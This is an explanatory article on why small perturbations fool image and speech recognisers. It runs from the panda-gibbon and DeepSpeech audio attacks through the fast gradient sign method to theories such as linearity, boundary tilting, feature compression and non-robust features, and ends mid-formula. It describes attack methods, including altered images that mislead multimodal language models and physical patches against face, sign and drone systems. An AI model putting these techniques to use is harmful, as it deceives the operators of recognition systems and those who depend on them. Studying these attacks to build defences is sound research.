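# Why small changes to images and sounds fool recognition systems

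## What recognition systems compute and what counts as a small change

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph or a recording, that someone has changed to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The change is usually small or looks harmless, and a person still recognises the input easily. Researchers have made adversarial examples for systems that name objects in pictures, transcribe speech, read road signs and detect malicious files.

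Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced the best-known image case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda and gave the result to GoogLeNet, then one of the most accurate networks for naming objects. The pattern changed each colour value by no more than the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. People see the same panda in both pictures, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one a gibbon. GoogLeNet is long out of date, but newer models can also be fooled. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, used subtly altered images to make GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe a different scene, with success rates of up to 93% even without querying the target model beforehand.

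Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of spoken sentences, and chose ten wrong transcripts for each. For each pair, they searched for a quiet sound that, when added to the recording, would make DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, output exactly the chosen words. They found one for all 1,000 pairs. On average, the added sound was about as quiet relative to the speech as the background noise in a quiet room is relative to a person talking. With slightly louder added sounds, they also made DeepSpeech transcribe clips of classical music as sentences. They gave the network every recording as a file, so the results don't show whether the added sounds would still work when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

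### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a colour photograph as a list of numbers. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, usually between 0 and 255, which makes 196,608 numbers. An image classifier turns this list into one label from a fixed set.

The classifier computes its label in layers. In a typical layer, each output is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant, with any negative result replaced by zero. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write this as max(0, Wx + b), where x is the input, W the table of weights and b the constants. Each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. The last layer gives one score per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.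 Because these probabilities are calculated from the numbers that make up the picture, any change to the picture has some effect on them. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, point out that a little more red in a single pixel slightly shifts the class probabilities.

A feature, or cue, is a quantity that the model computes from the input and uses to predict the label. One feature may depend on the outline of an ear, and another on a pattern in the fur that has no name. A feature is non-robust if a small change to the picture can reverse it, and robust otherwise.

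### From a recording to a transcript

A digital recording is also a list of numbers. Speech systems commonly use 16,000 numbers, called samples, for each second of sound, and each sample gives the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. Most recognisers first convert the samples into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, computes each column from 25 milliseconds of sound and starts a new column every 10 milliseconds, according to *On the Transferability of Whisper-based Representations for "In-the-Wild" Cross-Task Downstream Speech Applications* (2023). One second of speech therefore becomes 100 columns.

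Whisper's encoder turns the spectrogram into an internal representation. Its decoder produces the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder gives a probability for every possible next token, based on the sound and the tokens it has already produced (*Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings*, 2025).

DeepSpeech, the older system that Carlini and Wagner attacked, instead cuts each second into 50 frames and gives, for every frame, a probability for each letter, for a space and for a blank. A final step merges repeated letters and then drops the blanks, so the frames a, a, b, blank, blank, b become "abb". Both designs build a transcript from many small classifications in a row. An attacker who wants one particular false sentence has to make all of them come out as planned, which is harder than changing a single image label.

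### Training, boundaries and gradients

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on examples whose correct labels are known. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. For a speech recogniser, the loss uses the probability of the correct transcript instead. Any feature that raises the probability of the correct answer lowers the loss, whether or not a person would use that feature to recognise the panda or the sentence.

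A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two labels tie. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) describes the simplest case, which has only two classes. A detector computes one number for each file and labels the file malicious if the number is positive and legitimate if it is negative, so the boundary lies where the number is zero. The geometry is the same for pictures, but the space is much larger, since a picture of 196,608 numbers is a point in a space with 196,608 dimensions. A model can label every test picture correctly while the boundary passes very close to each one. An ordinary test does not reveal this because it checks only the pictures themselves, not the points around them.

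The gradient lists how much the model's output changes when each input number changes slightly, which shows how to move the input toward the boundary. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the model's weights, whereas an attacker leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the example. The perturbation is the change added to each number in the input. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed under a stated measure of size.

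*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules. The attacker receives an ordinary input x with the correct label y, and looks for the perturbation δ that maximises the loss L(x + δ, y) while keeping the size of δ within ε. Attackers usually can't find the best δ, so they approximate it. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, takes the least computation. A model that withstands an approximate search may still fail against a better one.

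### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers mostly measure the size of a perturbation by either the largest change to any single number, ignoring sign, or the square root of the summed squares of the changes, which is ordinary distance extended to many dimensions. For an input of three numbers, the perturbation (3, −4, 0) has a largest change of 4 and a root of √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. The perturbation (4, 4, 4) also has a largest change of 4, but its root is √48, or about 6.9. A limit of 4 on the largest change therefore allows both perturbations, while a limit of 5 on the root allows only the first.

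The choice between the two measures hardly matters with three numbers, but it matters a great deal with 196,608. Raising every value in a 256 by 256 picture by one level out of 255 makes the root of the summed squares about 443. Turning a single black pixel white makes it about 442. Under the first measure, the sizes of these changes are 1 and 255. A budget figure therefore means little without its measure. Szegedy and colleagues used a variant that divides the sum by the number of values before taking the root, which gives a typical change per value.

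Neither measure matches human vision well. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel. People barely notice the shift, but it changes almost every number and, in most pictures, counts as a large perturbation under any such measure. Two altered pictures can also lie equally far from the original while one looks untouched and the other plainly damaged. Researchers still use these measures because they are easy to compute and allow comparisons between models.

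The size of a sound is usually given in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which a tenfold increase in amplitude adds 20 decibels. A common measure of a perturbation's relative size is the signal-to-noise ratio, which *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) defines as 20 · log₁₀(size of the recording ÷ size of the perturbation), where each size is the square root of the sum of the squared sample values. A higher ratio means a quieter perturbation. The attacks on speech recognisers in *TransferBreaker* (2026) keep to a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 decibels, so the perturbation has about one five-hundredth of the energy of the speech. An analysis of four hours of these recordings found the words almost perfectly intelligible, with a faint hiss that a listener might notice in the pauses.

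Carlini and Wagner instead compared the loudest single sample of the perturbation with the loudest single sample of the recording, and reported the result as a negative number. Their first method averaged −31 decibels, which means the perturbation's peak amplitude was roughly 1/35 of the recording's. This figure is not directly comparable with the 27 decibels above, which was calculated over the whole clip.

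### Unnoticed, innocent-looking and random changes

Changes that nobody can perceive, visible changes that look harmless, and ordinary noise require different tests, but accounts of adversarial examples often fail to distinguish them.

Whether people can perceive a change has to be tested on people. A sound can be hidden by auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds close to it in pitch and time inaudible. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) used perturbations hidden this way to make four systems for cleaning up noisy speech produce unintelligible output, and tested whether expert listeners could tell the altered input from the original. For images, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. No pixel value had changed by more than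 2 levels out of 255. People chose the version that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network that had not been used to make the pictures chose it on 85.3%. The effect on people is tiny but reliable, so keeping changes this small does not guarantee that people are wholly unaffected.

Other changes are plainly visible, and work because they give onlookers no reason for suspicion. Printed eyeglass frames have misled face recognition, and black and white stickers have misled a road sign classifier. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes a patterned umbrella that a person points at a camera drone following them, to draw it closer. These patterns change the pixels they cover by far more than image research usually allows, but they may be the more realistic threat. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker would need a change that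 people cannot detect at all, and found no compelling case. For instance, someone who illegally streams a boxing match past an automatic copyright filter can visibly crop the picture, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight. Research on tiny changes is therefore better evidence about how models work than about what attackers will do.

Random noise causes far fewer errors than a perturbation of the same size designed to fool the model. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. One small network made no errors when the noise had a typical size of 0.1, and it misclassified 5% of the digits when the size was 0.3. Perturbations of size 0.058 designed for that network made it misclassify every digit. In another test, the classifier still got 51% of the digits right under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. Random noise does less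 harm because the effects of its pixel changes mostly cancel out, instead of adding up as they do in a designed perturbation. Good performance on grainy photographs or crackling telephone lines is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand a deliberate change.

### The discovery of 2013 and 2014

In 2004, two groups of researchers showed that altered messages could get past the spam filters of the day, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terms from the US standards institute NIST. In 2013, two other groups independently used gradients to alter inputs so that they fooled neural networks. Biggio and colleagues worked on handwritten digits and on PDF files that carry malicious code. Szegedy and colleagues worked on digits and photographs, and coined the name "adversarial examples".

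Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that would make a network produce a label of their choice. For every sample they tried, on every network, they found an altered version that looked close to the original. In one set of photographs the typical change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two levels out of 255, and the network labelled all the altered pictures they displayed "ostrich". This was unexpected because researchers had assumed that networks which did well on new photographs, as these did, would also handle tiny variations of familiar ones. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets that ordinary test pictures almost never fall into. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this explanation was unnecessary and proposed a simpler cause.

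The same papers introduced most of the distinctions that researchers still use:

- **White-box access** means that the attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, and can compute its gradient. Researchers assume it in order to learn how a system fares in the worst case.
- **Black-box access** means that the attacker does not know the parameters and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. An ordinary customer of a commercial service is in this position.
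- **Transfer** is the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. It lets a black-box attacker prepare the input on a stand-in model.
- **Adversarial training** means training a model on inputs that someone has changed to make it fail, together with their correct labels. In an early test by Goodfellow and colleagues it cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

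One surprising early finding was that perturbations made for one network can also fool another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of a collection of digits. Perturbations made for the first network misled the second on only 5.9% of the test digits. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to a typical size of 0.1, the figure rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. Accidents of one network's training should not transfer like this, so part of the explanation has to lie in the data or in the way such networks learn from it.

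Several kinds of evidence help identify the cause of these failures. Mathematical arguments can show that a mechanism is sufficient under stated assumptions, though real networks may not meet them. Training experiments can test whether a pattern that people overlook is enough for a model to learn from, while tests with controlled pictures and measurements inside networks can show which patterns a particular model relies on. Trials with loudspeakers, drones and vehicles establish whether an attack still works in the physical world, and records of products in use give some idea of how often failures occur without a researcher present. Attempted repairs also test an explanation, because a correct one should predict which remedies help.

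## Mathematical arguments: how many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that adversarial examples arise because many small changes add up. When a model sums a very large number of inputs, changing each one by an unnoticeable amount can change the model's answer, as long as the changes all push the sum in the same direction. The argument is easiest to follow for the simplest kind of classifier, which computes one weighted sum.

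### One weighted sum

Suppose that an input consists of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and that the model has one weight for each. The score is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The model gives one label if the score is above zero and the other if it is below. An attacker who may change each number by at most ε, and who wants to raise the score, should add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Each term then grows by ε times the size of its weight, so the score rises by

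ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

No other change within the budget raises the score more, because each term already gains as much as it can. If the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by ε · m · n. This rise grows with n, even though no single number changes by more than ε.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of many image classifiers, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Suppose the pixel values run from 0 to 1, every weight has a size of 0.001, and ε is 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Changing one number by ε shifts the score by about 0.000004. Changing all of them by ε, each in the right direction, shifts it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255, or about 0.59. In logistic regression, a standard classifier of this type, the score is the logarithm of the odds between the two labels. A shift of 0.59 multiplies the odds by 1.8, which changes the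 label only for pictures that were already close to the boundary. If each number can change by eight steps instead of one, the shift is 4.7 and the odds change more than a hundredfold.

If a coin toss decides whether to add or subtract ε for each number, every number changes by as much as before, but about half of the terms rise and half fall. The expected shift is zero, and the typical size of the shift (the standard deviation) is ε times the square root of the summed squares of the weights, or about 0.0015. That is smaller than 0.59 by a factor of 388, the square root of 150,528. For one second of sound with 16,000 samples, the factor is about 126. To typically produce as large a shift as a chosen change of one level, random noise would have to change every pixel value by 388 levels, more than the 256 levels available in an image file.

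The factor is exactly √n only if all the weights are the same size. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, the factor is about 310 for the same picture. If one weight is much larger than all the others, the factor is close to 1, and noise does nearly as much harm as an attacker. The same comparison works for ordinary distance, the other common measure of size. Fawzi (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that linear classifiers tolerate more random noise than chosen change by a factor proportional to √n.

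This is why a model can recognize a picture through heavy noise and still fail after a change that nobody can see. It also suggests that training on noisy pictures should help very little. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a kind of network whose error rate on attacked digits had dropped sharply after adversarial training. When they instead trained it on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack, the error rate on attacked digits stayed close to its original level, at 86.2% for one type of noise and 90.4% for another.

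Addition also partly explains why perturbations transfer between models. An attacker does not need to know the sign of every weight. Suppose that a stand-in model agrees with the target on only 60% of the signs in the example above. The 40% that are wrong cancel 40 of the 60 percentage points that are right, leaving a fifth of the full effect, or about 0.12. That is still almost 80 times the typical effect of random signs. A perturbation can therefore carry over between two models trained for the same task even if their weights are only roughly similar.

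### From a weighted sum to a network

Close to any given picture, a neural network usually acts like a single weighted sum. In the layers described earlier, each unit either outputs zero or passes on its weighted sum unchanged. As long as a change to the picture does not switch any unit between these two states, the whole network computes a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and the gradient lists the weights. Designers favour such units because they make networks easier to train.

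The fast gradient sign method applies the rule for weighted sums to the gradient. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, keeps only the plus or minus signs, and multiplies them by the budget:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The loss should then rise by about ε times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. The method needs only one gradient calculation. It finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget for a linear classifier with two labels, and approximates it for a network.

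Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on a logistic regression and a neural network. The logistic regression, which told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, got 99% of the digits wrong after the attack. The network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, mislabelled 87% of the attacked photographs and gave the wrong label an average probability of 96.6%. The allowed changes were not tiny. Each pixel in the digits could change by a quarter of the full range, which is plainly visible, although people can still read the digits.

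They took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the attack only needs a function to keep rising in the direction in which it first rose, and a function can do that even if it bends a great deal.

### Two objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the score also grows with the number of inputs. A sharper picture has more pixels for an attacker to change, but also more pixels that count toward the correct label. They enlarged the handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified took a perturbation of length 4.6 for the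 small pictures and 31 for the large ones. That is a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the classifier was no more fragile with fifty times as many inputs.

The objection is sound, as the worked example shows. Whether a shift of 0.59 matters depends on the picture's original score. Suppose pixel values are measured from mid-grey, so that they run from −0.5 to 0.5. A black and white picture whose pixels all lined up with the weights would score about 75, and a shift of 0.59 would not change its label. If its pixels bore no relation to the weights, it would typically score about 0.2 above or below zero, and the same shift could easily reverse the label. Having many inputs is therefore dangerous only when the pictures line up poorly with the weights.

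Tanay and Griffin also built a case without any adversarial examples. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on these images had weights near zero for the left half and equal weights for the right half. The smallest change that reaches the boundary therefore turns the right half grey, and a person would also call the result halfway between the classes. This classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and a large number of inputs are not enough to cause adversarial examples.

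Their own explanation starts from the fact that real pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If a boundary tilts along a direction in which the data barely vary, almost every picture stays on the correct side, but the boundary passes much closer to the pictures. In one of their examples, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and of one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data, so an accuracy test would barely detect it. But for a typical point that started one unit from an upright boundary, the distance to the boundary falls from about 0.99 to about 0.16, so an attacker would need a change less than a sixth as large.

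In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, the tilt depended on regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting every detail of its training examples. With a strong penalty, the digit classifier's weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, and it took a visible smudge to mislead it. With a weak penalty, the weights pointed almost at right angles to that difference, and faint, noise-like perturbations resembling the pattern on the panda were enough. Tanay and Griffin hypothesised that deep networks fail for the same reason. They also found that the usual penalty stopped helping once the pictures had gone through standard preprocessing, which suggests it may not help networks that transform their input many times.

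The second objection is that networks do not behave linearly between an ordinary picture and its adversarial version. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a way to find every point on a straight line through the input space at which a network switches from one linear formula to another. If the linear explanation held literally, both pictures would fall under the same formula, but the line between them crossed many switches. In one set of tests, the median line toward an adversarial example crossed 1.36 times as many switches as a random line of the same length. The gradient at the starting picture also poorly predicted the gradients farther along the line, with an average error above 250%. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer switches than ordinary ones, the opposite of what one would expect if too much linearity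 caused the vulnerability.

Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the linear explanation does not need a network to be exactly linear, only to have a gradient that stays roughly constant between the original picture and the altered one. The gradient in their networks did not stay roughly constant, but the attack still worked on the pictures they measured. Its success therefore depends on a weaker condition, that the loss keeps rising overall along one line. A robust network can be closer to linear than an ordinary one without contradicting the linear explanation, because small changes to the input have little effect on a linear function with shallow slopes.

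The comparison between aligned and random changes therefore holds despite both objections, since it depends only on many small slopes adding up in one direction and cancelling in most others. But the objections do refute the claim that linearity is the root cause, so something else must explain why the slopes are steep compared with the distance between the classes.

### What geometry adds

Some mathematicians have studied the problem through the geometry of high-dimensional space. In a ball with 150,528 dimensions, more than 99.9% of the volume lies within a distance of one hundredth of the radius from any given flat cut through the centre. This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of quantities that depend on many independent numbers to stay close to their typical value. If a classifier's inputs were spread evenly through such a ball, and each label covered a sizeable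 share of them, nearly every input would lie close to a boundary between labels, whatever its shape.

Assuming that photographs are spread evenly is a strong assumption, because they are not. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a weaker assumption. Its basic model draws each of two classes from its own ball of radius 1. The data may cluster within a ball, but only to a limited degree. The centres of the balls are a short distance apart, and the boundary between the classes is a flat surface halfway between the centres.

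Suppose that the centres are 0.1 apart, that there are 10,000 dimensions and that the data fill the balls evenly. The balls overlap almost completely, but the formulas give these results:

- The classifier mislabels fewer than two points in a million.
- Fewer than two points in a million can withstand the best possible push of length 0.1.
- Random pushes of up to five times that length cause errors in less than 0.4% of cases.

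A classifier can therefore be highly accurate, appear stable and still be extremely fragile, even when its training has no flaw. The results also hold for curved boundaries and other distributions, as long as the boundary stays close to flat and most of the data lie at a suitable distance from it. Nobody has shown that photographs and trained networks meet these conditions.

They also tested trained networks. For every image on which a chosen change succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as long as that change. The first three rows below give medians for small networks that each separated two classes. The last two rows are for standard networks with 1,000 classes.

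| Images | Numbers per image | Chosen change succeeds | Noise succeeds on those images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 784 | 53.0% | 57.4% |
| German road signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 36.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 90.0% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | 2.5% |
| ImageNet photographs, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | 1.4% |

Noise does far less harm to the largest images, as the square-root rule predicts, but the exact figures fit the rule less well. If the boundary were flat, a random perturbation of this length would succeed on a CIFAR-10 image less than once in a million tries. Trying 2,000 perturbations should therefore have affected almost no images, but it affected 41%. Either the real boundaries bend toward the images in other directions, or the attack, which searched along one direction per image, missed shorter paths to the boundary.

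The same theory shows why the existence of a nearby adversarial example does not explain how people find one so quickly. Suppose a picture made of 150,528 numbers lies near a flat boundary. Random perturbations a hundred times longer than necessary would cross the boundary at most once in about 3,700 tries. At ten times the necessary length, the chance is negligible. Random search would therefore take practically forever, but attackers succeed with one gradient calculation. In the two-ball model, the gradient points straight at the boundary because the boundary is flat, but a general argument about volumes does not guarantee this.

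In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) study networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. They prove that a single step along the gradient reverses the sign of the output with a probability that approaches one as the network and its input grow, even as the step becomes vanishingly small compared with the input. Earlier proofs limited how wide the layers could be, but this one does not. It also shows that the network is nearly linear only along the gradient, which is the only direction the attack uses, rather than assuming this for every direction around the input.

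This happens because random weights align poorly with any picture, as in the worked example, so the pixels' contributions to the score mostly cancel. The contributions of a step along the gradient all add up, so a step of roughly 1/√n of the picture's length is enough to outweigh the original score. For a picture of 150,528 numbers, that is about 1/388. Training adjusts the weights to line up with the pictures, so the theorem does not carry over to a trained network. It does show that fragility can be present from the start, so training would have to remove it.

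### Feature compression

Even an ideal classifier tolerates more random noise than deliberately chosen change. The square-root factor explains why noise tests miss the weakness, but it can't explain why networks are weaker than they need to be. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*. They compare a network's tolerance of chosen changes with that of the best possible classifier, instead of with the network's own tolerance of noise. Their University of Iowa paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

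The main proof uses artificial data built from d random columns, each containing d numbers drawn from a bell curve. Each input is made by adding or subtracting every column, so there are 2^d different inputs. An input's label is the sign given to the last column. The ideal classifier in this comparison gives any input the label of the nearest of these known inputs. Inputs with different labels lie at least a fixed multiple of √d apart, so an attacker has to make a change of that order to mislead the classifier.

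A linear network that outputs exactly +1 or −1 for every input has no such protection. Its score must not depend on the signs of the other columns, so it can use only the part of the last column that is perpendicular to all of them. The whole column has a length of about √d, but this part typically has a length of about 1, however large d is. An attacker only has to reverse this part, so the network withstands about 1/√d of the change that the ideal classifier can withstand. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression because the network uses only a short piece of a long, robust feature.

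They compared the prediction with linear networks trained on data of this kind with d = 12. Of 50 networks, 20 classified all the training data correctly, and 18 of those had weights close to the predicted direction. For these 18, the predicted tolerable change averaged 33% of the ideal, and the value calculated from the trained weights was 36%.

For networks with several non-linear layers, the proof covers only a small neighbourhood of a single input, where a linear approximation holds. It gets the √d factor by treating the gradients and the difference between the classes as unrelated random lists. Gao and colleagues tested the theory on only four photographs, all of English springer spaniels. For each one, they found the Afghan hound picture closest in pixel values, then attacked the network Inception-ResNet-v2. The attack needed a change of 6% to 8% of half the distance to the hound picture.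 The theory had predicted 3% to 8%, but for one picture its prediction was too low by a factor of more than two. The four perturbations also had almost the same length, from 5.80 to 5.87, which may reflect the attack's step size more than the smallest change that would have worked.

The choice of ideal classifier is a larger problem. Finding the nearest known input is the right strategy for the artificial data, but not for photographs, where distance in pixel values is a poor guide to what a picture shows. A classifier that gave each photograph the label of the nearest known one would resist small perturbations but get many ordinary photographs wrong. The gap between a photo classifier and the best possible one is therefore unknown. The University of Iowa (2026) announced the result as evidence that deep networks are "fundamentally limited" with high-dimensional data, a much stronger claim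 than the proofs support. *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026), a two-page version, has a more cautious title.

Compression alone cannot be the cause. In an earlier version of the idea, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, argued that a digit classifier must be fragile because it reduces 784 pixel values to 10 outputs. But the classifier for half-black and half-white pictures reduces 10,000 values to a single score and has no adversarial examples. The newer version avoids this problem because it depends on the angle between the direction the network uses and the direction that separates the classes, and in the half-black and half-white case these directions are the same. Barsbey (2026), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, found a related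 weakness in networks with a different kind of compressibility, in the structure of their parameters, and the weakness persisted under adversarial training. Superposition, the overlap of features inside a network, may also create such weak directions.

Feature compression has much in common with boundary tilting. In the Iowa data, the short remainder is a direction in which the inputs vary very little, and the network's boundary depends on it entirely. Tanay and Griffin attributed this kind of dependence to overfitting, which better regularisation might fix. In the Iowa construction, however, a linear network can label every input correctly only by relying on the fragile direction. A non-linear network could in principle be accurate without relying on it. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can represent functions that resist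 small changes, but that ordinary training does not require it to learn one.

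## Mathematical arguments: why training for accuracy rewards weak patterns

Ordinary training rewards any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that a small change can reverse. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a small mathematical example in which many weak patterns together predict the label better than one reliable pattern does. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), by most of the same researchers, argues more generally that small changes fool models by reversing real patterns in the data, which models learn because those patterns raise accuracy. This would explain why a model's output can change steeply over distances much shorter than the gap between the classes.

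### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues consider two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input x into one number. They rescale it so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Writing E for the average over the data, they define three terms:

- A feature is **useful** if it correlates with the label, so that E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero.
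- A useful feature is **robust** if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed change to every input, so that E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero. The minimum runs over all perturbations δ within the budget.
- A useful feature is **non-robust** if this worst-case average is negative, which means that an attacker can make the feature point to the wrong label.

The same feature can be robust under one budget and non-robust under a larger one.

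The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is the negative of the average of y times the score, where the score is a constant b plus a weighted sum of features. It can be rearranged as

−b · E[y] − Σ w_f · E[y · f(x)].

This loss depends on each feature only through its usefulness, so two equally useful features lower it by the same amount per unit of weight, even if only one of them stays useful under every allowed change. The losses engineers use in practice also depend on how features overlap, but they are computed only on unaltered inputs, so they don't depend on δ either.

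For a feature that is a weighted sum of the input numbers, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out exactly how much an attack removes. If the feature is a·x/s, where a is the list of weights and s is the standard deviation of a·x, its worst-case correlation is

E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖* / s.

‖a‖* is the sum of the absolute weights if the budget limits the largest change to any number, and the length of a if it limits ordinary distance. Small changes therefore weaken a feature most when the data vary little along it relative to ‖a‖*.

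### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature equals the correct label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. Suppose also that there are 10,000 weak features, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the correct label.

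The sign of a single weak feature is right only 50.8% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average's sign is right 97.7% of the time. A model that had to choose between the strong feature and this average would be more accurate with the average. The best possible classifier uses both and is right 99.2% of the time.

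An attacker can move every number by a small amount toward the wrong label:

| Largest change to each number | Strong feature is right | Average of weak features is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 97.7% |
| 0.0036 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 84.1% |
| 0.02 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.04 | 95% | 2.3% |

A change of 0.04 is 4% of each weak feature's standard deviation, but it moves the feature's mean from 0.02 on the correct side to 0.02 on the wrong side. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.96 and keeps its sign. The accuracy of the classifier that combined all the features falls from 99.2% to below 10%.

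The attack lowers the strong feature's correlation with the label from 0.90 to 0.86 and the averaged feature's from 0.89 to −0.89, so by the formal definitions the strong feature is robust and the averaged feature is non-robust. Before the attack, the strong feature has a slightly higher correlation than the averaged feature but a lower accuracy, so a feature can be more "useful" in the formal sense and still be less accurate.

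The example also suggests why perturbations transfer: models trained on separate samples of these data would all rely on the same weak features.

Averaging helps this much only because the weak features' errors are independent. If the errors of each pair of weak features had a correlation of just 0.01, the average of the features would be right only about 58% of the time, and adding more weak features would hardly help. Training would then favour the strong feature. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so single pixels are a poor match for the weak features. The argument therefore applies to photographs only if they contain many other patterns that are close to independent.

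Goh looked for such patterns in small photographs of trucks and frogs, using the main directions in which the photographs vary as features. The directions that captured fine detail were less useful and less robust, and no single direction was clearly both useful and non-robust. Adding up many non-robust directions, with signs chosen to match the label, produced a feature that was useful and non-robust.

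Goh also found a flaw in the definition. Combining a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though only the robust part is predictive. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point, but replied that a model that had learned only such combinations would have failed in their experiments with relabelled images.

### Two distances that disagree

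A second model from Ilyas and colleagues covers features that differ in how fragile they are. The two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, with the same covariance Σ, a table that describes how much the data vary in each direction. The classifier learns the values of μ and Σ that make the training data most probable, and labels an input x by the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each direction by its variance, so directions in which the data vary little count heavily.

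In the learned model, the size of a step is measured in standard deviations of the data, which is called the Mahalanobis distance, while the budget limits the step's ordinary length. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 in a wide direction and 0.1 in a narrow one. A step of length 0.1 uses the same amount of the budget in either direction, but it covers a tenth of a standard deviation in the wide direction and a whole one in the narrow direction.

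The theorem lets the adversary choose any perturbation δ, at a price of C times its squared length. Take the loss to be the squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to the centre of its own class, which is twice the negative log-likelihood apart from a constant. In d dimensions, the attack raises the average loss by

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d,

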